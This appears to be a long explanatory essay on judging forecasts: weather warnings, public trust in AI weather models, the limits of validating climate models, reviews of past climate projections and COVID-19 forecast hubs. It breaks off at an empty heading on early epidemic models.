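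| About 5:30 am | The county's emergency management coordinator wakes up |

Nim Kidd, the head of the state's emergency agency, complained that the amount of rain that fell there "was never in any of those forecasts". The weather service's defenders pointed to the warnings. Both had a point, because they were judging different things. The rainfall forecast was too low, since more than 10 inches fell in places. But the first flash flood warning came almost three hours before the emergency declaration and didn't depend on predicting the total correctly.

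Others blamed federal staff cuts. The forecasters' union said that the local office had enough people, and the office had put extra staff on the overnight shift. But the person who coordinated warnings with local officials had left in April, and nobody had replaced him. We can't tell from the timeline whether he would have woken the right people.

Later testimony moved much of the attention from the forecast to what happened after it. At a legislative hearing in Kerrville on 31 July, the county's emergency coordinator said he had been ill and asleep during the critical hours. The sheriff said nobody had woken him until after 4 am. The county had no flood sirens along the river. It had discussed a warning system for years but failed to get grants for one. Texas then passed laws on flood sirens and on emergency plans for summer camps.

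The forecast may still have had room for improvement, but the death toll is a poor measure of its quality. Even a more accurate rainfall total would have had to reach people who were asleep, many of them in places with poor phone coverage. And if the heaviest rain had fallen a few valleys away, the 1:14 am warning would have been counted as another false alarm.

### Confidence in AI forecasts

In 2026 the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about physics-based forecasts and forecasts that AI might produce in the future. *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% would be confident using physics-based forecasts for both everyday and important decisions, compared with only about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI.

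AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on many measures, so this gap doesn't reflect the forecasts' actual records, but most people have had no chance to learn that. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* adds that about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with fewer than 1% for physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, which shrinks the gap in perceived accuracy from 33 percentage points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls this "rational scepticism", which seems fair because people were comparing a service they had used for decades with something hypothetical.

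The wording of the question probably matters too. In YouGov's American poll, 28% thought human meteorologists were more reliable than algorithms and 5% thought the reverse, but 45% thought they were equally accurate. Human forecasters have relied on computer models for decades, so many people who preferred humans were already using forecasts made largely by algorithms. Outright opposition to AI also seems limited, as *The Great Trust Deficit* quotes Pew Research Center figures showing that 74% of people think AI should play at least a small role in weather forecasting.

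People's opinions of a forecasting method may not predict how they respond to a warning. After the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people surveyed in the area knew about it, and 97% of those said they had taken action. Few of them probably asked what kind of model produced it. The Met Office plans to repeat its survey on AI in the coming years, which should show whether confidence rises once people have some AI forecasts to judge, including wrong ones.

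## Why long-range models are harder to test

The Met Office can run an AI model and a physics-based one every day and have a useful answer within a year about which forecasts rain better. Nobody can test a model of the climate in 2080 this way. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls tomorrow's rain a "weather-like" problem and the distant climate a "climate-like" one. Outside meteorology, forecasting the daily price of crude oil is weather-like because one method can produce hundreds of forecasts, while forecasting what would happen to the euro if Greece left the eurozone is climate-like because it may happen only once. Developers also tend to replace the model behind a climate-like forecast long before the outcome is known.

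### What makes weather forecasts testable

| Condition | Tomorrow's rain | The climate in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | A new case every day | One outcome |
| Quick outcomes | One day | Decades |
| A fixed target | Same gauge and threshold, in nearly the same climate | The climate, society and the models all change |
| A reference forecast | Climatology or persistence | "No change" or "the past trend continues" |

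Long-range models are harder to test mainly because there are fewer cases to check them against. Suppose a forecaster gives events an 80% chance, and a critic suspects that they happen 60% of the time. With 40 independent forecasts, a sensible rule is to side with the forecaster if at least 29 of the events happen. This rule would wrongly reject the forecaster about 9% of the time if the true rate is 80%, and wrongly accept the forecaster about 7% of the time if it is 60%. With only ten forecasts and a pass mark of eight, those error rates rise to about 32% and 17%.

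In the invented 100-day rain record, 20 forecasts gave an 80% chance of rain, so collecting 40 would take about 200 days, or somewhat longer because weather comes in spells. Collecting 40 seasonal outlooks for the winter would take at least 40 years. Collecting 40 ten-year forecasts, each starting when the last one ends, would take 400 years.

There are ways to speed this up, but they gain less than you might expect. Forecasters could issue a new ten-year forecast every year and have 40 results after 49 years. But each would share nine of its ten years with the next, so one unusual run of years could spoil or rescue many of them. They could also test many regions at once. If the results in any two regions had a correlation of 0.2, then 50 regions would provide only as much evidence as

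50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 4.6

independent ones, and even an unlimited number would never be worth more than five. Forty independent results would still take almost 90 years.

Running a model on past dates helps more, but the number of past dates is limited. ECMWF's *Seasonal prediction over Europe* (2010) describes seasonal forecasts for 1981 to 2005, with 11 ensemble members for each start date. These cover only 25 winters, and running more members can't add any, because "the observations have only 1 member".

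The climate may also change during the years it takes to collect enough cases to test a model. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* gives the example of the British seasonal forecast for the winter of 2009–10. The forecast gave a 20% chance of a cold winter when calibrated against the previous 40 years, but would have given more than 40% if calibrated against the previous ten. This is probably because recent winters had been milder, so a winter didn't have to be as cold to count as a cold one.

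Of the four conditions, having a reference forecast is the easiest to meet for long-range models, since anyone can write down "no change" in advance. But when the climate is warming steadily, almost any model that predicts warming will beat "no change". A forecast that continues the recent trend is harder to beat, and it is a fairer reference if the question is whether the model adds anything beyond simple extrapolation.

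### If you can't predict next month's weather

Palmer (2016), in *A personal perspective on modelling the climate system*, distinguishes climate projections from weather forecasts. A weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state at a later time. A climate projection estimates how the statistics of the weather would change under assumed emissions, and depends much less on the starting state. People sometimes overlook this difference and argue that nobody can predict the climate decades ahead if they can't predict the weather next month.

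Lorenz's pencil-and-paper rule shows how the second task can be possible when the first is not. Each step turns one number between 0 and 1 into another, and a tiny error at the start soon ruins the forecast. But over a long run from a typical start, the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in ten is above 0.9. If you change the rule by multiplying every result by 0.9, the sequence is still chaotic and you still can't predict the hundredth number, but you can be certain it won't be above 0.9.

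*Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory* (Lucarini, 2015) applied a more general form of this idea to a climate model, using test runs to predict how the model's average behaviour across an ensemble would respond to rising carbon dioxide. The two-week limit on weather forecasts therefore doesn't rule out predictions about climate.

Part of the argument still holds, however. In the pencil-and-paper example you know exactly how the rule has changed. Climate scientists have to work this out from models that use approximate formulas for clouds and showers, and the same formulas affect next week's forecast. Hurrell, Meehl and colleagues (2009) emphasize in *A Unified Modeling Approach to Climate System Prediction* that processes on different time scales interact. Palmer's example is the blocking anticyclone, an area of high pressure that can sit over Europe for weeks and bring drought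 or bitter cold. A model that produces too few blocking anticyclones can't give reliable seasonal forecasts of cold winters there, and is also a poor guide to whether such winters will become rarer.

The argument is also stronger for the near future and for small areas. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, reproduces an estimate by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton of where prediction errors come from. Over short periods, especially in one locality, the largest source is the path the weather happens to take. This variation averages out over longer periods. A projection of rainfall in one county over the next ten years is therefore subject to much the same uncertainty that makes a forecast for next month unreliable.

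People often reply to the argument that anyone can predict July will be warmer than January. This shows that statistics can be predicted without predicting individual days, but it makes the task look too easy, because forecasters have seen many Julys and have no record of a modern climate with twice as much carbon dioxide.

### Wrong inputs or a wrong model?

Climate scientists usually publish projections, which are estimates of what would happen under assumed conditions. If actual emissions differ from those assumed, an error in the projected temperature may come from the assumed emissions, the model or both.

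Modellers can separate errors in a model from errors in its assumed inputs by rerunning the original model with what actually happened. Suppose a town's groundwater model projects that the water level will fall by 10 metres in 20 years if pumping rises by half. Pumping doubles instead, and the water level falls by 25 metres. Rerun with the actual pumping, the original model gives a fall of 18 metres. Of the 15-metre error, 8 metres came from the assumption about pumping and 7 from the model.

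Groundwater modellers have for decades checked old predictions against what later happened. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) cites a review of five such studies in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, though several had matched past data well. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in a way they hadn't anticipated. Five studies are a small sample, but both problems occurred in a field where the physics is fairly well understood.

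The split requires the original model, without later improvements, and a good record of the inputs. Modellers who already know the outcome may also prefer whichever estimate of the pumping makes their model look better. And if they can blame the inputs after every failure, no outcome will count against the model. The remedy is to settle beforehand what would count as a failure, as Popper recommended for probabilities. Here that means archiving the model and listing which quantities are inputs.

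A good result on the rerun also does little to help a town that dug its wells for a 10-metre fall. Although only 7 metres of the error matter for judging the model, all 15 matter for judging the advice, unless the town was clearly told to plan for other rates of pumping.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A hurricane forecast can change the amount of damage by prompting people to prepare, but it doesn't change the wind, so meteorologists can still compare the predicted winds with the actual winds.

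Forecasts of epidemics, traffic or bank failures don't have this protection, because the thing they predict depends on what people do. Suppose a town would have 1,000 infections if nobody were warned, and that every two infections in the published forecast frighten people into preventing one. A forecast of 1,000 would then lead to 500 infections, and critics could call it a wild exaggeration. A forecaster who wanted to be right could look for a number that stays true after people react to it:

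f = 1,000 − f/2, so f = 667

Publishing 667 would give a perfect forecast and 167 more infections than publishing 1,000. Here the more accurate forecast is the less valuable one.

Modellers can avoid this problem by publishing the forecast as a projection of 1,000 infections if behaviour stays the same. Behaviour then becomes an input, like the pumping, and they can rerun the model with the actual behaviour. But behaviour is much harder to measure than pumping, and nobody observes what would have happened if people hadn't reacted. If an alarming projection doesn't come true, it may have prevented a disaster or it may have been wrong, and the final number of infections isn't enough to tell which. A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, the bank's failure isn't evidence that it was already in trouble.

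### Why matching the past is weak evidence

Modellers have few future outcomes to test long-range models against, so they rely heavily on how well a model reproduces the past. But they usually know the past when they build the model, and they adjust uncertain quantities until the results match it.

Greenhouse gases heat the planet, while particles of air pollution cool it by reflecting sunlight. In the invented example below, two models agree about the greenhouse gases but disagree about the cooling and about how strongly temperature responds.

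| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past heating from greenhouse gases, in units | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Past cooling from pollution, in units | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Warming per unit of net heating | 1.0°C | 0.5°C |
| Past warming | 0.8°C | 0.8°C |
| Warming if greenhouse heating doubles and the pollution disappears | 4.0°C | 2.0°C |

Both models fit the past temperatures perfectly, so you need evidence other than more past temperatures of the same kind to decide which to believe. A direct measurement of the cooling from pollution could provide it.

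As a safeguard, modellers often tune a model on one part of the record and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues found that the model usually does badly on the second part, so the modellers adjust it again and end up using the test data for tuning too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Even if the test data are never used for tuning, they may cover too short a period to reveal small errors that grow over a much longer forecast.

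Climate models can reproduce past warming well and still differ widely in the actual temperatures they simulate. Palmer's example is a well-known graph in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, in which models follow the twentieth century's warming of about 0.75°C quite closely. The graph shows each model's departure from its own average for 1961 to 1990, and those averages differ by more than 2°C. Choosing the models with the most accurate average temperature wouldn't help, because they have significant errors elsewhere, which suggests that several faults are cancelling out. Palmer doesn't think this undermines the case for cutting emissions, since the models consistently show that rising carbon dioxide brings a substantial risk of dangerous change. He is mainly concerned about how large the change will be and how it will affect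 particular regions.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because modelling centres share ideas, data and the limits of current computers. Suppose each model's error has a part common to all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.6°C. A single model is typically wrong by 1°C. Averaging 20 models almost removes the individual part, but the average is still typically wrong by

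√(0.8² + 0.6²/20) = 0.81°C

The models would differ by only about 0.6°C, so anyone who treated their spread as the uncertainty would be overconfident. A daily weather forecaster would discover this within months by comparing the spread of the forecasts with their errors.

The IPCC used judgement to allow for differences between climate models and the real climate. According to Thompson and Smith, its 2013 report took the range containing the central 90% of model results for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. This raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about a third, a much bigger change than most refinements to the models would make.

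### Can anyone verify such a model?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. They use the example "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Suppose it rains and the author is out. The statement looks false until you learn that her mother has died. It left out a circumstance that nobody thought to mention, and models of nature always leave some out. Finding her at home wouldn't prove that it was raining, since she might also have stayed in to work on a sunny day. Likewise, a model can match the data for the wrong reasons.

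Oreskes and colleagues were writing while US agencies used models to argue that a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste for thousands of years. Calling those models "validated" made their results sound more certain than they were. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to say how well a model fits particular data. They think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and challenging existing ideas.

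The logic is sound, but it applies equally to weather models. Nobody has verified ECMWF's model in this sense, yet people have good reason to act on its forecasts. Long-range models are harder to trust because much less evidence supports them, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence comes in degrees. Some modellers kept the disputed word "validation", and Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors considered validation essential and others impossible. Oreskes herself, in *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017), describes models as indispensable.

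In 2009 the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed asking whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true. A model might be good enough to show that the world will warm substantially but useless for choosing the height of a bridge over one river. This is close to how people judge weather forecasts, where the same ensemble can be valuable to one user and worthless to another.

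Someone has to show that a long-range model is adequate, but they can't do it by counting successes when the forecasts span decades. Oreskes and colleagues noticed a related difficulty at the Nevada site, where one team tried to show that its models were "adequate" for meeting federal regulations, but this assumed that the regulations themselves were adequate.

Thompson and Smith start from Parker's question and propose two ways to answer it, which they describe as ways out of "model-land". Model-land is the imaginary world where the model is perfect and the share of runs with some result is the real probability of that result. The first way out is to test forecasts repeatedly on new cases, which works only for weather-like problems. The second is for experts to state how far they expect reality to differ from the model, including the chance of something the model can't produce. Their main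 example of the second is the IPCC's two-thirds figure.

They also want forecasters to say when a model provides no useful information. Working with a group of humanitarian charities, they found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were good enough several days ahead for the charities to release money and act. They expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no information, and in those cases they would tell the charities to decide on other grounds.

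This is good advice, but expert judgement is also hard to test. There are too few outcomes to check whether they fall inside the IPCC's adjusted ranges two-thirds of the time. The experts had also worked on the models they were judging. Their allowance for error is probably better than none, since making none would mean assuming that the models are perfect, but its exact size deserves little confidence.

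### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

The sharpest disagreement is about errors in a model's structure. Data can improve a model's uncertain settings if its equations are right. Smith points out that a model of a real system may have no right settings, because no version of the model is correct. Thompson and Smith call the effect of such errors the "Hawkmoth Effect". It is like the butterfly effect, except that the small error is in the equations instead of the starting state. An ensemble can't correct for this because every member uses the wrong equations.

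Smith made a similar case with the philosopher Roman Frigg and the climate scientist David Stainforth in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*. They criticized UKCP09, a set of official British projections that gave probabilities for changes in local climate on a 25 km grid. They accepted that planners need local information, for instance to decide how high to build a flood barrier. But they argued that models with large known errors couldn't give trustworthy probabilities at that level of detail so far ahead.

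The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin replied in 2016 that the general argument against such models relies on an analogy with simple chaotic systems, and that much of climate science differs from those systems in important ways. They also thought it unclear how much of climate science the argument was meant to discredit.

A small structural error in a model can ruin its forecasts of the state but barely affect its long-run statistics. Suppose your model of Lorenz's rule wrongly multiplies every result by 0.999. Even if you start from exactly the right number, your forecasts will be worthless within about a dozen steps, as the Hawkmoth Effect implies. But if you use the same model to estimate what share of the numbers will be above 0.9 in the long run, the answer is still about 10%.

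This supports Winsberg and Goodwin to the extent that the climate behaves like the example, and nobody can assume that it does. Model error can also affect some statistics much more than others. The energy entering and leaving the planet constrains its average temperature, while rainfall in one 25 km square depends on winds that models simulate less well. It seems reasonable to accept the warning about local probabilities without extending it to the prediction that the world will warm.

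### Correcting climate projections with seasonal forecasts

*Toward seamless prediction* (Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, 2008) proposed using tests of seasonal forecasts to adjust local climate projections. Seasonal forecasts can be checked against observations. If a model's seasonal probabilities prove overconfident, the paper suggested, its climate probabilities should be reduced to match.

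Suppose a model projects that by 2080 there will be a 60% chance of a summer as dry as the driest third of past summers. The same model's seasonal forecasts of dry summers have a reliability line with half the correct slope, so when the forecast rises 20 points above the usual 33%, the observed frequency rises by only 10. Applying the same correction to the projection gives

33% + 0.5 × (60% − 33%) = 47%

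If the line were flat, the corrected figure would be 33%, and the projection would tell planners nothing about dry summers.

This could easily happen. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, rated ECMWF's seasonal forecasts on a scale of 1 to 5. Temperature forecasts scored fairly well, but forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe got the lowest rating, "dangerously useless", because dry summers tended to be less frequent when their forecast probability was higher. Taken literally, the correction would then turn a projected increase in dry summers into a decrease, and a few decades of forecasts are weak evidence for that.

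*A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness* (Palmer and Weisheimer, 2018) reports two objections by other climate scientists to the whole idea. In 2009, Adam Scaife and colleagues argued that seasonal forecasts predict natural fluctuations, which are largely irrelevant to the long-term response to greenhouse gases. In 2016, Peter Stott and colleagues argued that a model can correctly estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular extreme event even if nobody could have forecast that event.

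Palmer and Weisheimer answered with an imaginary machine in which balls roll down channels into one of two cups. In "reality" the channels twist, so a ball that starts on the right ends up on the left. The "model" has no twist. When balls are dropped at the top, half land in each cup in both versions, so their long-run averages agree. Switching on a fan, which stands for greenhouse gases, sends fewer balls into the right-hand cup in the model but fewer into the left-hand cup in reality, so the model predicts the opposite of the real change.

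Testing the model's forecasts would have revealed the fault before anyone switched on the fan. When balls start at certain points partway down, the model gives them a 0% chance of landing in the left-hand cup, but they always land there. This example is also a reply to Stott and colleagues. A ball balanced at the top is unpredictable, and the model correctly gives each cup a 50% chance. A reliability test therefore checks whether a model correctly identifies both predictable and unpredictable cases.

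The machine proves that such a link is possible, but Palmer and Weisheimer designed it so that one fault would spoil both the forecasts and the long-term response. They regard reliable seasonal forecasts as necessary, though not sufficient, for trusting a projection. Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, dispute that they are necessary. A seasonal forecast also depends on fast-changing patterns that may matter little for the long-term response, so a model could fail the seasonal test and still get the climate right. If they are correct, a poor seasonal record is a reason to be suspicious of a model's projections, but it does not justify reducing every projection in proportion.

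In *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016) tested the correction without waiting for the end of the century. They treated a detailed version of a Japanese model, with grid points about 20 km apart, as if it were the real world, and used a coarser version, with grid points 180 km apart, to predict it. They checked the coarser version's seasonal forecasts for 1979 to 2003, then used the results to correct its projections of wet and dry seasons for 2075 to 2099. The correction brought the projections closer to the detailed model. The largest improvement was for dry Mediterranean summers, where the error fell by 34%.

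These results are weaker than they sound. For each region and season, Matsueda and colleagues chose the amount of correction that worked best against the detailed model's future. They could also choose no correction, so the procedure could never make the error larger. The size of the improvement also didn't seem to depend on how unreliable the seasonal forecasts had been, although the method is supposed to use that information. Perhaps the coarse model exaggerated many changes, in which case any method that moved its probabilities towards 33% would have helped. Both versions also used the same sea temperatures, so the experiment didn't test errors in the ocean.

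A more modest use of short forecasts has better support. Before each weather forecast, data assimilation compares a model's prediction from about six hours earlier with new observations. Faults in one process have had little time to spread and cancel faults in another. Palmer describes how he and Mark Rodwell used these comparisons to reject certain formulas for storm clouds. Climate models with those formulas had predicted especially strong warming, but the formulas fitted observations in stormy regions very badly within hours. Six-hour tests can reveal errors in clouds, which are among the main reasons that projections of warming differ, but they can't reveal errors in slow processes such as ocean circulation.

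## How long-range models used in policy have fared

Some long-range models, such as the first computer projections of global warming from around 1970, are now old enough to check against decades of observations. Epidemic models and economic forecasts cover only weeks to a couple of years, but changing behaviour and rare events cause the same difficulties for them, and there are far more of them to check.

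### Seventeen projections of global temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. The study compared the warming each one predicted after its publication with observed warming through 2017, or through the end of the projection if that came first. A projection passed if the 95% interval for the difference between predicted and observed warming included zero. Ten passed, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

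The reference forecast was no change in temperature. The average skill score was 0.69, roughly the score of a projection whose warming rate is 31% too high or too low.

A forecast of no change was a fair reference in the 1970s, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades, and extending that trend would have given even worse forecasts. This makes the early successes impressive, though some of them came partly from errors that cancelled each other. Several 1970s models ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the projected warming, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which reduced it.

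The best-known projection in the test is the one that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988 and presented to the US Congress. Hansen gave three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It predicted 54% more warming than occurred. But it also assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. As a result, its forcing, which is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance, grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing the warming per unit of forcing:

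1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing, and the wrong inputs account for the rest of the 54%. Judged on that basis, its skill rises from 0.48 to 0.79. Part of the remaining gap arises because the model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea. This difference makes model trends about 7% too high, and correcting for it would reduce the ratio of modelled to observed warming from 1.21 to about 1.13.

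After the adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, but the improvement is smaller than this suggests. Skill scores rose for eight projections, fell for eight and stayed the same for one, so the average was still 0.69. The true forcing is uncertain, mainly because the cooling from air pollution is hard to measure, and this makes the adjusted comparison less precise and therefore easier to pass. For one projection from 1970, the uncertainty range for skill widened from between 0.57 and 0.99 to between −0.11 and 0.94.

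The adjustment can also show that a projection did well by luck. Another 1970 projection, by J. Murray Mitchell, scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 after the adjustment, because its model was too sensitive and its forcing too low. The adjustment can also break down altogether, as it does for Hansen's Scenario C, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions. Forcing in that scenario hardly changes after 2000 while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases, so dividing the temperature change by the forcing change is a poor test of the model. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, accepts in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the right correction isn't obvious.

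The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr replied to Schmidt that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He is right about the forecast as published, and a government that planned for Scenario B would have planned for too much warming by 2017. Several different projections can all be consistent with the same observations if the uncertainty is large enough, which weakens Pielke's earlier argument that the IPCC's successive projections couldn't all be right because they disagreed with each other. Agreement with observations therefore shows that a projection was roughly right, but not which of two similar models to prefer.

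The 17 results also overlap heavily, because all the projections are compared with the same temperature history and most cover many of the same years. They are closer to one long test that many models passed than to 17 separate tests.

### The record warmth since 2023

The years since 2023 have been a harder test than the one that ended in 2017. In Carbon Brief's January *State of the climate* review, Hausfather (2026) compares four groups' start-of-year temperature predictions with the results. The predictions were notably too low for 2023, somewhat too low for 2024, and close for 2025, which was about 1.44°C above pre-industrial levels. The research group Berkeley Earth put the odds of the 2023–25 warmth arising from greenhouse gases and natural variation alone at less than one in 100. Cuts in sulphur pollution, which had been cooling the planet, probably explain some of the extra warmth.

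Whether climate models predicted this depends on the models and the period. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which Hausfather wrote in December 2025, compares the last three generations of models.

| Models used in the IPCC report of | Known inputs up to | Warming since 1970 | Warming in the last 15 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2000 | About right | Too slow |
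| 2013 | 2005 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| 2021 | 2015 | About 23% too fast | About right, or slightly slow |

Most of the period since 1970 had already happened when developers ran the older models, so the models' good agreement with observations over the whole period is weak evidence of forecasting skill. In the more recent years, which had not yet happened, the models simulated slower warming than observed. For trends that start after about 2003, the observed warming is faster than in 95% of runs from the 2007 generation of models.

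The last 15 years aren't long enough to settle whether those models are too insensitive. The observed warming rate was about 0.4°C per decade, but the period began with a La Niña, which cools the planet, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it. Hausfather estimates that people caused about 0.27°C of warming per decade. He also recalls that warming seemed to slow between 1998 and 2012, when critics accused models of running too hot, and that the gap between models and observations largely vanished afterwards. The recent gap is larger than that one and in the opposite direction.

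In January 2026 Hausfather predicted that the year would be about 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels and probably between the second and fourth warmest. After a record-breaking El Niño developed, Hausfather's November 2026 update of *State of the climate* raised the estimate to 1.52°C, with a 67% chance of beating the 2024 record. That chance varied by dataset, from less than 20% in ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the EU's Copernicus service, to 97% in Berkeley Earth's. Hürriyet Daily News' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026) reports that Copernicus itself put the chance of tying or beating 2024 at 20%. Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, reported that November was on track to be the warmest on record.

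In June, Hansen's group had predicted that 2026 would be a record year. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) based this prediction on their view that the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than most scientists think. A record would support their view, but not by much, because such a strong El Niño makes a record likely even if they are wrong. Suppose a record had an 80% chance if they are right and a 50% chance if they are wrong. A record would then favour their view by only 1.6 to 1.

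Estimates that remove natural swings are better tests of the trend. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that this warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years. Hausfather forecasts about 1.7°C for 2027, with a 96% chance of a new record. His forecast can be checked much sooner, but it tests knowledge of El Niño as much as of greenhouse gases.

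### Rainfall in particular places

Reservoir planners need to know about local rainfall, where the models have a weaker record. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce past changes. It sorts the results into successes, where models get both the direction and the size of a trend right; partial successes, where they get only the direction right; and discrepancies.

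| Trend | Result |
|---|---|
| Global average temperature | Success |
| Heavier extreme rainfall, worldwide | Success, but less certain for regions |
| Growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics | Partial success: the real change is larger than in most runs |
| Stronger winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, with its effect on European rain | Discrepancy: models miss it |

This should have been an easier test than Hansen's, because the modellers gave the models the actual emissions and other influences. Newer models haven't solved the problem. Pillai (2025) cites one study in which the 2013 generation tended to underestimate observed rainfall trends, and another in which the 2021 generation did no better.

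Some of these failures may be due to chance, since even a perfect model would rarely reproduce the exact sequence of wet and dry decades that occurred in one region. Bosong Zhang separated chance from model error using many runs of several atmospheric models, and found that natural variation shapes most regional differences in rainfall trends since 1980. Some individual runs matched the observations. A fair test is therefore whether the real trend falls within the spread of a model's runs. The trend in the North Atlantic jet generally falls outside it, which points to a fault in the models.

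*Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, reports that researchers see these discrepancies accumulating but say they don't weaken the case for cutting emissions. That seems right, since the case rests mainly on the global trend. But the discrepancies matter to a water company that wants to know whether one river will have more or less water in 2050.

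### Forecasting COVID-19 a few weeks ahead

Epidemic forecasters, unlike climate modellers, got a huge number of results in a short time. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory in Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in a common format before anyone knew the outcomes. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks, a total of 556,050 predictions.

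The reference was a form of persistence whose central forecast was that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure. About two-thirds of the models beat it. The Hub also combined all eligible forecasts into an ensemble, which was more accurate overall than any contributing model. Errors grew with lead time and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

Half a million predictions are much less evidence than they seem, because they cover only a few national waves. A model that misjudged one wave would have been wrong in dozens of states at once.

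Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead. It reports that ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Hospitals needed the forecasts most in those weeks, and a good average over the whole pandemic would hide how poorly the forecasts did then.

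*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change in cases, and a third failed to beat a straight line through recent figures. The study evaluated forecasts of cases, whereas Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of deaths, so their apparently opposite results are not directly comparable. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters can anticipate many of them, but they have less warning of cases. The study of cases also scored single-number forecasts by percentage error, which favours models that guess low. If there are 100 cases, a forecast of zero is wrong by 100%, but a forecast of 400 is wrong by 300%. This score also ignores the models' stated uncertainty.

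Both studies still give reasons to doubt a typical single model. The case for using the ensemble is stronger, although the more critical study found no advantage for ensembles.

### Scoring a scenario after its assumptions fail

The course of an epidemic beyond a few weeks depends on vaccines, new variants and what people decide to do. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, therefore asked several teams for projections under the same sets of assumptions. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes 16 rounds of projections extending 3 to 24 months ahead. Each round usually varied two assumptions, such as how many people would get vaccinated and whether a new variant would appear.

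This makes the results hard to score. Suppose one scenario assumes that 60% of people get vaccinated and another assumes 80%. If the real figure is 78%, it makes sense to score only the second scenario. But if a variant that neither scenario assumed then becomes dominant, neither matches the actual conditions.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) compared each scenario's assumptions with later data on vaccination, variants and other factors, then judged the projections for the periods when the assumptions had stayed close to reality. The assumptions stayed close for an average of 22 weeks, until an unexpected variant arrived. During those periods, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

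This is a sensible way to judge the models, as long as the evaluators use the assumptions, and not the number of deaths, to decide which weeks to drop. Otherwise they could excuse every failure. Even then, the remaining weeks are likely to be easier to predict, because the variants that made the scenarios' assumptions false also caused some of the largest surges.

Someone who had to plan for a whole year needs a different figure. Suppose the ranges contained the outcome 95% of the time for 22 weeks and only 30% of the time afterwards. Over 52 weeks they would contain it

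(22 × 95% + 30 × 30%) ÷ 52 = 57.5%

of the time. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows how a well-calibrated scenario can still give a badly overconfident picture of the year ahead. Users need to hear how long earlier scenarios lasted, as well as how well they did while they lasted.

### Did the early epidemic models fail?

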